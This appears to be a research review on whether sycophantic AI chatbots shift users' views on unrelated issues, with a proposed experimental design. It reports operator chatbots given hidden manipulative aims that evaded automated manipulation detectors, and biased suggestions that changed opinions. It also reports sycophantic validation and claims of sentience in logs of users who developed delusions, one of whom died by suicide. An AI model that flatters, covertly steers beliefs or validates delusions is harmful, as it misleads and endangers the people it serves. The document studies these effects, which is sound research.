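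Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also shifted people's views more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this is because people who accept a suggestion end up writing the biased opinion themselves, and psychologists have long known that arguing for a position can persuade the person making the argument.

Naaman's team told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but their views still shifted. Orchinik and Rand halved an AI's persuasive effect with a warning, but the AI in their experiments was openly making a case, so a suspicious reader had something to argue with. Autocomplete gives the reader much less to argue with. If Ruth asked the chatbot to help her write to her local council about rents, she might take on more of its slant than if she had asked for its opinion.

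These results concern which side people ended up on, but framing can change even when the side doesn't. *Reactive Writers* (2026) provides the best evidence on framing. It studied what people wrote about when an assistant favoured or criticised social media. Over 1,290 writing sessions, the favourable assistant mostly suggested subjects such as global connections and access to news, while the critical one suggested addiction and bullying. The subjects people discussed shifted with the suggestions. Both assistants brought up contact with friends and family, so a subject doesn't always belong to one side.

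Someone who accepts the critical assistant's suggestions could keep the same overall opinion of social media but come to think of it mainly as a question of addiction. Ruth, similarly, could go from asking whether tenants can stay in their homes to asking how many flats get built. But *Reactive Writers* compares what people wrote while the assistant was making suggestions. To find out whether they had adopted its framing, researchers would have to ask them about social media later, without the assistant, and see which considerations they raised.

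The assistants in these experiments never flattered anyone, yet people adopted their slant. This shows that an unnoticed slant can change views on public issues, so the final step in spillover, from the chatbot's answer to Ruth's opinion, is plausible. But it also means that she could adopt the chatbot's slant on rents even if the quarrel played no part. Agreement may add little if people already accept suggestions without noticing.

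### Persuasion in ordinary advice

The researchers deliberately biased those writing assistants. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) instead looked for persuasion in conversations where nobody had asked for it. They took questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of how things work. They had five AI models answer simulated users, and used another model to label each reply with any of 40 persuasion techniques it used.

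Of 7,657 AI replies, 7,654 contained at least one technique. The most common by far was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of replies. A good adviser should give reasons, so this total is less useful than a comparison with people who answered the same questions on Reddit. Of their 372 replies, only 63% contained any technique and 23% appealed to logic.

Framing was the second most common technique, appearing in 34% of the AI replies and about 5% of the human ones. The label presumably covers only the more noticeable cases, since every answer stresses some considerations over others. GPT-5 used framing most, in roughly 43% of its replies. The models already used a lot of framing by default, but they used much more when the researchers told them to be as persuasive as possible, and they prompted the user to reflect much less often.

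The techniques also changed with the subject. In the mental health conversations, 53% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 20% overall, and affirmation and compliments were more common too. In the political conversations, 76% of replies appealed to logic. A quarrel with a sister is probably closer to a mental health problem than to a question about marketing. If so, the same model would tend to comfort Ruth about her sister, which could earn her trust, and then reason with her about rents, where its analysis would look impartial but its slant could matter.

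The audit used simulated users, so it can't show whether that sequence persuades anyone. Its labels for the rarer techniques are also uncertain, because the two human annotators who set the standard agreed only moderately on them. But the audit does make one version of the mirroring objection harder to defend, because the models used nearly the same mix of techniques whether the simulated user vented, argued, asked for facts or told a story. Much of what they said was therefore not a response to the user's manner.

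### When somebody chooses the slant

The slants discussed so far arose by accident in training or were invented by researchers. An operator, meaning a company that runs a chatbot on someone else's model, can also add a slant through its instructions to the model. The mirroring objection doesn't apply here, because the operator can let the chatbot agree with users about everything except the subject the operator cares about. A firm that owns rental housing could run a friendly general assistant that takes Ruth's side about her sister, but instruct it to discourage support for rent control whenever the subject comes up.

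Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested chatbots with hidden aims on 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants each chose a realistic question, such as whether mental health apps help people, and rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100. For the apps question, the statement was that paid tools generally work better than free practices. Participants then talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated their belief again.

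The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six versions of the chatbot. Two had a harmful hidden aim, such as selling something or making the user more dependent on AI. Another two had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user. The last two had no hidden aim and were instructed to give balanced advice. Within each pair, one version used personal information from a questionnaire and the other did not.

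People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues don't specify whether the comparison group had a neutral chatbot, a well-meaning one or either. If it included well-meaning chatbots, part of the difference could come from people they had steered away from the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues also report that beliefs changed by about 16 points on average, but this covers all six groups and counts movement in both directions, so it doesn't measure the effect of the hidden aim.

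The researchers scored the transcripts with four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and almost none of the scores was related to how far people's beliefs moved. Models that predicted the change directly from the conversation did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. An operator's chatbot could therefore pass a check for manipulative language and still change its users' beliefs.

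Flattery was one of 17 tactics in this experiment, which also included fear, guilt, false urgency and appeals to authority. At each turn, a chatbot with a hidden aim received three tactics chosen at random and could use one or none. The experiment didn't compare hidden-aim chatbots that could use flattery with ones that couldn't, so it can't show whether flattery made them more effective.

Shen and colleagues describe a relevant earlier experiment, in which Sabour and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots with hidden aims moved people towards harmful choices about money and emotional problems. Chatbots that were also given explicit psychological strategies were only slightly more effective than those with the hidden aim alone. If flattery works like those strategies, an operator might gain little from it within a single conversation.

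The design also prevented spillover between subjects, because the chatbot had instructions to stay on the user's original question and to bring the conversation back if it went off topic. The flattery, the hidden aim and the belief under test therefore all concerned the same subject. No experiment appears to have given a chatbot a hidden aim on one subject and varied whether it agreed with people about another.

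An agreeable model could also undermine its operator's plans. Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4o to oppose people, and it still drifted towards their views. But in Shen and colleagues' experiment, human raters found that the chatbots pursued their hidden aims quite consistently, scoring them 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.4 for the neutral versions. The results may differ because Jiang's participants had an opinion to defend in a debate, while Shen's had come for advice. If so, the landlord's assistant would have the most trouble with committed supporters of rent control, who would argue until it moved towards their view. Ruth, who has no firm opinion and has just heard that she was right about her sister, would resist it much less.

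## What happens over weeks and months of use?

If Ruth uses the chatbot for months, it may tell her she was right about her sister, her manager and a friend who keeps cancelling. Most experiments on agreeable AI last one session, so they could miss an effect that builds up only over many conversations, or overestimate one that wears off as people get used to the praise. In some studies, participants have a single conversation and answer questions again weeks later. This measures how long a change lasts, but researchers need repeated conversations to find out whether it grows.

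### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most relevant long trial. They randomly gave 1,364 Americans a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers picked topics in which someone had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody, as Ruth did when she refused to lend money. All the AIs ran on GPT-4o, which tends to agree with people even without instructions to, so the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from the neutral version's replies.

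The sycophantic AI affected where people wanted to go for advice. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to turn to their AI and to close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so it doesn't seem to have built up slowly. It seemed to come from feeling understood by the AI, not from feeling more certain. Feeling understood did grow over the three weeks, however, and grew faster with the sycophantic AI.

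People with the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 (d = 0.20). The researchers suggest that friends and family compared poorly with the AI. People with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, but the difference was only 0.13 points for people with the sycophantic AI. Both groups used an AI, so part of the difference in satisfaction could come from the neutral AI raising it.

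Two other outcomes are the nearest existing measures of a general shift in outlook. These are intellectual humility, roughly a person's readiness to accept that their beliefs might be wrong, and how favourably people rated themselves against the average person. If months of agreement made Ruth surer of her judgement in general, her humility should fall and her self-rating should rise. Neither measure differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups (d = 0.01 and 0.06), although Rathje and colleagues had found higher self-ratings after a single political conversation. The sycophantic group also didn't feel significantly more certain of their perspectives than the neutral group.

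The trial was large enough for these results to be evidence against a big effect. The reported p-value for self-rating implies a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, so an effect of 0.3 is very unlikely but one of 0.15 is still possible. People also rated themselves slightly higher compared with specific people in their lives (d = 0.11), but that could be chance (p = 0.08).

Neither outcome was measured with a probe question about the world. Ruth could remain as humble as ever and still adopt the chatbot's view of rent control, and deferring to it might even feel like humility to her. The trial's closest measure of deference was whether people intended to act on the AI's advice. Those intentions were stronger with the sycophantic AI, but it often advised people to do what they already wanted to do.

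### A chatbot that remembers

The AIs in that trial kept no memory between a user's 12 conversations, whereas Ruth's chatbot may remember the quarrel. Jain and colleagues found that stored information about a user made several models more agreeable, so a trial with memory might have found larger effects.

Two other long trials varied the AI's memory but not its sycophancy. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships once a day for five days. The AI received summaries of earlier conversations for some people, a profile based on a long questionnaire for others, and no personal information for the rest. People felt closer to the AI and thought it more competent as the days went by, but neither kind of personal information detectably affected these changes.

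The growing belief in the AI's competence matters for Ruth because Biswas and colleagues found that such confidence carried over, weakly, from one task to another. She might come to trust the chatbot on housing just by using it often. Any trust she gained from its agreement would add to that, but Akbulut and colleagues didn't vary how much the AI agreed with people, so their study can't measure that effect.

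After the fifth conversation, the researchers gave everyone a task unrelated to relationships. Participants had to find plausible new uses for a household object, and the AI offered suggestions, some of which were impossible. People whose AI had used personal information accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. The group whose AI had a memory accepted more of the plausible ones, by about half a suggestion on average (p = 0.027), but the researchers didn't correct this result for the many comparisons they made. Few studies test whether days of personal advice make people less careful about an unrelated subject, and this one found little sign that memory has that effect.

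*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with about 2,000 British adults, half of whom were also given an AI that remembered them. This half rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other half. They saw it as slightly more of a friend, but didn't find it more likeable, engaging or helpful. Wiping the chat history may therefore have limited Ibrahim and colleagues' trial less than one would expect, unless memory matters mainly by making a chatbot more sycophantic.

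### Fewer second opinions

An agreeable chatbot could affect Ruth's wider views without persuading her of anything, if fewer people then had the chance to correct her. Suppose she normally rings a friend after a family row. They talk about her sister, then about rents, doctors and the news, and the friend sometimes tells her that something she read is nonsense. If the chatbot has already made her feel heard, she may not ring, and would miss the friend's opinion on all of these subjects.

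Some of Ibrahim and colleagues' shorter studies support the first step. In a survey of 228 people, participants said they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. The sycophantic AI provided both. In another study, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then imagined raising it with a particular friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26), and they expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). Both effects were somewhat stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

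Akbulut and colleagues found that after five days, people whose AI had either no personal information or a memory were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than at the start. People whose AI had the questionnaire profile showed no such drop for friends and experts. The study had no group without an AI, so the drop might have happened anyway, for instance because people answered the same questions differently the second time.

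Talking to an AI could also make people harsher towards others. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues suggest that habits people form with obedient chatbots carry over into how they treat each other. They describe an experiment by Tey and colleagues in which everyone talked to the same GPT-4 model, but some thought it was a man or woman called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI later judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24). If Ruth became a harsher judge of other people, she might dismiss a friend's objection she would once have considered. However, the experiment varied who people thought they were talking to, not how much the AI agreed with them. Gu and colleagues expect sycophancy to strengthen such habits but acknowledge that there is little long-term evidence.

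The main evidence against a loss of correction is that people in the three-week trial spent as much time with others as before. The difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups was close to zero (d = −0.03), and people felt about as well understood by others. In a four-week study that Gu and colleagues describe, people who used AI more socialised less, but they may have used it more because they were already seeing fewer people. Time together is also a crude measure of correction, because Ruth could see her friend every week but stop mentioning the things she now asks the chatbot.

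Even then, the damage might be modest. Suppose Ruth tells friends about half of what she learns from the chatbot, and they catch 40% of the mistakes they hear. They would correct 20 of every 100 mistakes, leaving her with 80. If she told them a quarter less, they would correct 15, leaving her with 85. Her friends can help only where they can tell that the chatbot is wrong. They are likely to notice mistakes about her sister, whom they may have met, but less likely to notice mistakes about the supply of flats.

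### Beliefs that changed, and for how long

Kirk and colleagues found that a general belief changed over a month of use. They used activation steering to make an AI more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user. People talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. By the end, those with the warmer versions scored 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale of belief that AI systems really are conscious. Among 1,506 other people who had only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant.

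The researchers conclude that people generalise from one AI to all of them only after repeated conversations. But they questioned the single-conversation group after a month without the AI, and the others right after their last conversation, so one conversation might have had an effect that faded. The warmer AIs also talked as if they had feelings, which bears directly on whether AI is conscious, so the effect is mostly ordinary persuasion. The steering also made the model more sycophantic, and the trial can't separate the two influences.

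The same trial gives a reason to think that influence based on liking would fade. People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They never found the warmer versions more helpful. People did become sadder about their conversations ending over the month, but mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access to the AI, so this may reflect the coming loss more than a steadily growing attachment.

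Half of the participants discussed British policy proposals with an AI that argued for each one, and they rated their support before and after every conversation. Those ratings could show whether a warmer AI becomes more persuasive over time, but the paper's main results concern attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI.

The effects of a single conversation sometimes fade quickly and sometimes last for weeks or months. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that a chat of no more than ten minutes shifted what people said they valued towards more personal concerns (d = 0.37 to 0.51), but the shift had weakened by the next task. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a persuasive chatbot made people judge breaches of moral norms more leniently or more strictly, and that the change was, if anything, larger two weeks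 later. The effects of Costello and colleagues' debunking conversations also lasted for two months.

In both cases where the effect lasted, the chatbot tried to change people's minds about a particular matter. Telling Ruth she was right may be more like the conversation that briefly changed what people cared about. If so, it would be more likely to influence her view of rent control within the next five minutes than a week later.

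*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of agreement over time, because it included a follow-up at least a month after the conversation. Its chatbot posed as a supporter of the user's own party or the opposing one, and either agreed or disagreed with the user about a political issue. The study compared conversations that fitted people's expectations (an ally who agreed or an opponent who disagreed) with ones that didn't. Both groups included agreeing and disagreeing chatbots, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of surprise than the effect of agreement.

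### Users who became deluded

Long conversations have ended very badly for some people. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. One of the 19 died by suicide. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had an AI model label the logs. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21%.

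These delusions often covered several subjects. One user went from drugs and medical misdiagnoses to new discoveries in physics, then tried to found a church. Moore and colleagues think, from their reading of the logs, that believing the chatbot was sentient often came first and led to other delusions. Beliefs about unrelated questions could plausibly shift this way, because someone who thinks she is talking to a newly awakened superintelligence has a reason to believe what it tells her about physics, and presumably about rents too.

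We can't tell from the logs whether agreement caused any of this. The researchers chose people because they had been harmed, and left out logs without signs of delusion. They had no logs from similar people who used a chatbot just as heavily and stayed well. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages by one of their counts and more than 80% by another, but it might be nearly as common in ordinary conversations. Their definition is also broad, since it includes summarising what the user said to show understanding.

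The influence could also run from the user to the chatbot. A person who is becoming unwell may write more often and more grandly, and an agreeable chatbot will then reply in kind. The logs fit the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated, but they would look much the same if the illness had started before the first message. We also can't tell how common such cases are from 19 people who came forward.

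*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots would continue the conversation histories of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and found that these newer models still behaved in ways typical of such spirals. The test isolates the chatbot's contribution to the next reply but doesn't measure how that reply affects a human reader.

### One and a half million conversations

Logs from ordinary users give a better idea of how rare severe cases are. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's view of reality. In a severe case, the AI might confirm a delusion or supply made-up information. They found severe potential for distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.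 In 0.048%, they found signs that distortion had actually happened, such as the user acting on a false belief.

This happened most often through sycophantic validation, and the AI rarely made things up outright. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Ruth's chatbot would be guessing at the same thing if it told her why her sister kept asking for money. Most of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation.

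The study's broader measure also covered users who handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. At least a moderate risk of one of these problems appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on society and culture or on health. Ruth's quarrel, her question about rent control and her question about the vaccine fall roughly into those three categories. But these figures are averages over different conversations. Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow anyone across conversations, so they couldn't tell whether a user whose chatbot had validated her about a relationship was more likely to accept a distorted answer about politics.

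For the same reason, the figures can't show how many people are affected. If severe cases were spread evenly across users, more than half of the people who had three conversations a day would have at least one severe case in a year. If the same 1% of users had all the severe cases, about one in 13 of their conversations would be a severe case.

Rare events are hard to count accurately, too. The classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels. If it wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. But the researchers think they also missed many cases of real distortion, because people who leave with a false belief rarely come back to report it.

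Between late 2024 and late 2025, problems became more common in conversations that users rated. The researchers don't know why. Claude may have changed, or the people who rated it, or how much they told it. Conversations with at least a moderate risk of distortion also got a thumbs-up more often than average.

### A simulation of values that stop changing

No trial has followed users for years, but Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated what might happen to a whole society. Each of 1,000 imaginary people has a personal AI that keeps a picture of their values. At every step, three things happen:

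1. The AI updates its picture, closing a fraction *λ* of the gap between the picture and the person's current values.
2. The person's values move towards the AI's picture, by a fraction *α* of the gap.
3. The person also learns from experience, moving by a fraction *w* towards the values that would best suit current conditions.

The simulation adds some random change and a pull towards the values of the person's neighbours. Without those additions, and if conditions change at a steady speed in one direction, the person ends up behind by

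lag = speed of change × (*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*).

Without the AI's influence, *α* is zero and the lag is the speed divided by *w*. The AI multiplies this lag by 1 + *α*/*λ*, which doubles it at the researchers' default settings, where *α* and *λ* are both 0.1. The AI adds to the lag because its picture of people is always slightly out of date. In the simulations, people under stronger AI influence also took longer to recover after a sudden change in conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk value lock-in.

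One mathematical model represents sycophancy as a number between 0 and 1. The higher the number, the less people notice how outdated the AI's picture of their values is. At the default settings, a person whose values differ from that picture by 0.5 units would use the AI 29% of the time if it weren't sycophantic, and 78% of the time if its sycophancy were 0.8. But the AI's effect on her values in the model's equations doesn't depend on how often she uses it, so sycophancy makes her hand more tasks to an out-of-date assistant without changing her values any further.

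The result follows from the assumptions, and the researchers present the model as a quick way to explore ideas before running more realistic tests. They assume that everybody has an AI, that some set of values suits current conditions best, and that an AI has more influence on someone when it follows its picture of them more closely. They didn't estimate the strength of that influence from experiments. The model's AI never tells anyone that conditions have changed, although a real chatbot might tell Ruth about a new study of rent control before her friends hear of it.

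The AI in the model has no opinions of its own to pass on, so the model doesn't describe far spillover. The AI would keep Ruth close to what she used to think about rents, whereas far spillover would move her towards what the chatbot says. The model also leaves out the possibility that she stops asking her neighbours, because using the AI doesn't weaken their influence on her.

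## How could spillover be measured?

An experiment lasting about an hour could test every step from an AI adviser agreeing with a user about a quarrel to the user changing their answer about rent control. Most of its components already exist in studies that each tested one step.

### A quarrel, then unrelated questions

In stage one, each participant describes a recent quarrel with a friend or relative and discusses it with a chatbot for eight turns, as in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment. The researchers randomly assign the chatbot to agree with the participant, stay neutral or challenge them, and keep its tone and style the same in all three conditions.

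Ibrahim and colleagues made their challenging AI by inserting a hidden exchange into the conversation, in which a user told the model to point out flaws and contradictions. They checked their AIs by testing them before the study, having another model judge a sample of the conversations, and asking participants how much the AI had validated or challenged them. A spillover experiment would need similar checks, above all to confirm that people don't take the neutral chatbot's replies as approval.

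In stage two, participants read answers to several probe questions. The researchers write two equally long and accurate answers to each question in advance, one on each side, and choose at random which one a participant sees. Ruth, for example, might read a case for rent control or a case against it. The researchers tell some participants that the answers come from the chatbot they have just used, and tell others that the same answers come from a different one.

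Writing the answers in advance prevents the chatbot from adapting them to details of the quarrel. A live conversation would be more realistic, and researchers could follow the method of Frantzi and colleagues, who told GPT-4o to hold a position without telling it to persuade anyone. But they would have to check that the model argued for its assigned side. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a model asked directly what to do with £97 gave all of it to charity 20 times out of 20, yet people who had talked to the model donated about as much as people who had received no advice.

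Some questions are unsuitable for randomly assigning which side participants hear. Researchers should not try to talk half of the participants out of a vaccine they need, so any medical question would have to be about a choice on which the evidence is balanced.

Before the experiment, a separate group of people ranks the probes by their distance from the quarrel, much as Cruz's students mapped political issues. For Ruth, lending money to relatives would be near, paying for a parent's care further away, and rent control or a ban on cars in city centres further still. Fixing the ranking in advance stops researchers from deciding that a question was "far" only after they see that answers to it changed.

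### The quantity to estimate

Suppose participants rate their support for rent control from 0 to 100 after reading the chatbot's answer. Where the chatbot stayed neutral about the quarrel, people who read the case for rent control average 56, and people who read the case against it average 47. The chatbot's choice of side makes a difference of 9 points. Where the chatbot agreed about the quarrel, the averages are 60 and 48, a difference of 12 points. The experiment estimates how much agreement added to the chatbot's influence:

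extra influence = (for − against, after agreement) − (for − against, after neutrality) = 12 − 9 = 3 points.

Each answer therefore pulled its readers about 1.5 points further towards its own side than it would have done after a neutral conversation.

Average support across both sides also rose, from 51.5 to 54. This doesn't count as extra influence, because it happened whichever side the chatbot took. People who have just been told they were right may be in a good mood and approve of most proposals. A link between beliefs could also move the average up or down.

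Researchers should report both numbers, since the shift can also be spillover. If beliefs about the quarrel spread to related beliefs, the shift should be largest on the near probes and should also appear on a few probes the chatbot never answers. If people trust the chatbot more or check it less, the gap between the two sides should widen even on the far probes.

### What each comparison rules out

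If researchers randomly assign which side the chatbot takes, supporters of rent control are equally likely to read either answer, so the chatbot can't seem influential just because its users already agreed with it.

Comparing the challenge group with the neutral group shows how much influence the chatbot loses by disagreeing. If the gap were 9 points after both agreement and neutrality but only 5 after a challenge, agreement would not have increased the chatbot's influence.

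Attributing the answers to another chatbot tests whether the extra influence depends on who is speaking. If the gap also widens to 12 points for the "different" chatbot, Ruth's opinion of her own chatbot can't explain the increase. Agreement may have made her less defensive and therefore more open to arguments from anyone. Or she may have come to trust chatbots in general. Biswas and colleagues describe research that makes this plausible, finding that people generalise bad experiences from one AI to others. To separate these explanations, the researchers could show another group the same text presented as a newspaper column.

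Participants may also guess the purpose of the study and try to help, which is harder to rule out. Randomising the chatbot's side doesn't prevent this, because participants who think they are supposed to follow a friendly chatbot can follow it in either direction. Researchers could present the two stages as separate studies and include irrelevant questions. Frantzi and colleagues hid their question about feminism among others on social media and climate change. Outcomes that require participants to spend money or make an effort also help, because people have less reason to fake them.

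### Opinions, estimates and checking

Participants can mark their opinions on a 0-to-100 slider before and after reading the answer. Shen and colleagues chose sliders because they pick up small changes better than scales with only a few points.

Where the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the adviser's:

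weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose Ruth first guesses that a rent cap would reduce building by 10%. The chatbot estimates 30%, and she changes her estimate to 18%. She has moved 8 of the 20 points, so the weight she gives the chatbot's advice is 0.4. In experiments of this kind, people typically give a weight of about 0.38 to advisers they know little about and 0.48 to those they believe are experts. If agreeing with Ruth about a quarrel raised the chatbot's weight by 0.1, that would be about as large an effect as being thought an expert.

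Researchers often record movement away from the advice as zero. That would be a mistake here because it would hide any backlash against flattery, and some of Bonomi's readers did move away from a speaker they disliked. The measure also becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the advice were 30% and Ruth moved from 29% to 31%, her weight would be 2.

The researchers can measure checking by planting errors in scripted answers like those in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. Participants could get twelve short factual answers, four of them wrong, and a search button. They would earn a bonus for each correct decision but lose a little time for each search. Yazan and colleagues found that most people either always checked or never did, so the bonus and the delay should make some answers worth checking and others not. Afterwards, the researchers would correct every error.

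Researchers should measure how often people accept the adviser's right answers as well as its wrong ones. If agreement raised acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 46% and of right answers from 80% to 86%, people would have become more willing to accept the adviser's answers whether or not they were right. If only acceptance of wrong answers rose, people would have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as we would expect if they had stopped checking.

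An experiment that gives everyone an answer can't show whether agreement makes Ruth more likely to ask the chatbot about rents. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this demand by asking people, before most decisions, whether they wanted to use the chatbot for that task or save it for a later one. The researchers acted on these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly without disrupting the rest of the experiment.

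### What Ruth writes later

Opinion ratings can miss a change in framing. To test for such a change, the researchers could write two answers about rent control that reach the same conclusion. One would discuss whether tenants can stay in their homes, and the other how many flats get built. A few days after reading one of them, participants would write a hundred words about what a city should consider before it caps rents. The researchers would record which consideration each person mentioned first and how much of the text dealt with it. As with opinions, they would calculate the effect of the chatbot's framing when it had earlier agreed with participants and subtract the effect when it had stayed neutral.

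Participants have to write this text without AI. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of AI increased the share of essays that took no side by 68.9%, compared with a group without AI. If Ruth used AI that heavily, the researchers would be measuring the model's framing instead of hers. A simple precaution, described in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, is to disable pasting.

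That study also compared each person's text with the messages their chatbot had sent them, and with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The share of a person's distinctive words that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for their own conversation than for the other person's. The longest shared phrases averaged only about one and a half distinctive words, so people weren't copying sentences.

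The comparison with a stranger's conversation removes words that anyone would use about that dilemma. But a chatbot also repeats what its user says, so some of the shared words may have come from the participant. Assigning the framing at random avoids this problem, because Ruth had no part in choosing it.

The people who code the texts shouldn't know which framing or chatbot the writer had. An AI judge can do most of the coding if researchers check it first. Frantzi and colleagues coded 57 transcripts by hand, used 38 of them to refine the judge's instructions and tested it on the other 19, where its codes matched the human codes 92.1% of the time. Such a figure can be misleading when nearly every text belongs in the same category, because a judge that always gave the most common answer would also score well. Researchers should therefore report how far agreement exceeds chance.

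### Opinions and actions

Ruth may change her mind about rent control without changing what she does about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 people in the UK to support real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. Participants rated their support and could then sign with their name and email address. The AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

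The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight.

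These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. With only 15 points, the correlations are also too imprecise to rule out a true correlation of 0.5. The finding about facts is stronger evidence that opinions and actions can respond to different things.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and it increased signing mainly among those who did. Agreement might work similarly. If Ruth already favoured rent control, a chatbot she felt close to might get her to sign a petition without changing her opinion, so her slider rating would stay the same. To detect this, researchers could let participants sign a real petition on either side, or divide a small sum between a tenants' group and a charity that builds homes.

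A study that measured only what participants thought of the chatbot could make the opposite error and report spillover when their decisions hadn't changed. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, people liked the AI's advice better than a human's, but it made no difference to how much they gave.

### How many people it would take

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. To compare two group averages on these terms, the number of people needed in each group is about

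2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For an effect of 0.1, this gives about 1,570 people per group.

That would be enough for a simple experiment in which the chatbot always argued against rent control and the researchers compared average support after agreement and after neutrality. But they couldn't tell whether any difference came from the chatbot's influence or from people's mood. The full experiment estimates a difference between two differences, so it combines four averages, each with its own random error. For an effect of the same size, it needs about 3,140 people in each of four groups, or some 12,500 in all. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that, with the same total number of people, the margin of error is twice as large for a difference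 between differences as for a simple difference, and halving it takes four times as many people.

If ratings of rent control have a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.1 is the 3 points in the example. About 350 people would be enough to detect the 9-point gap after a neutral conversation. Detecting that agreement widens this gap by a third would take 36 times as many people. The statistics blog Data Colada has a similar calculation for studies that try to weaken a known effect. If the effect shrinks by 70%, each group needs four times as many people as in the original study.

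(Randomising the side isn't what makes the experiment expensive. When the gap widens by 3 points, each person moves only 1.5 points further. If each person moved 3 points further towards the chatbot's side, some 3,140 people in all would do, the same total as in the simple experiment.)

Researchers can also ask each person several questions. Each person could answer eight far probes, with the chatbot arguing for four of the proposals and against the other four. Because the amount of information depends mostly on the number of answers, 1,570 people answering eight probes each would provide about as much as 12,500 people answering one. This estimate assumes that everybody is equally easy to persuade. If the gap varied between people with a standard deviation of 9 points, the study would need about 1,850 people.

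Showing that the effect is specific to one chatbot is harder, because the researchers would have to compare its extra influence with that of the "different" chatbot. That takes four times as many people, or about 7,400, and the challenge group would add roughly 930. An experiment this large would be feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited considerably more people.

### The trouble with asking repeatedly

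Asking for an opinion before and after the chatbot's answer also improves precision, because it removes much of the variation between people. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) encouraged political scientists to use such repeated measurements. An earlier version, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reported large gains in precision and little or no bias across six studies.

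*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reanalysed one of those studies, which asked people about government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". Using both answers from each person cut the standard error, a measure of random error in the estimate, from 0.070 to 0.033. A researcher who used only one answer from each person would need more than four times as many people to get the same precision.

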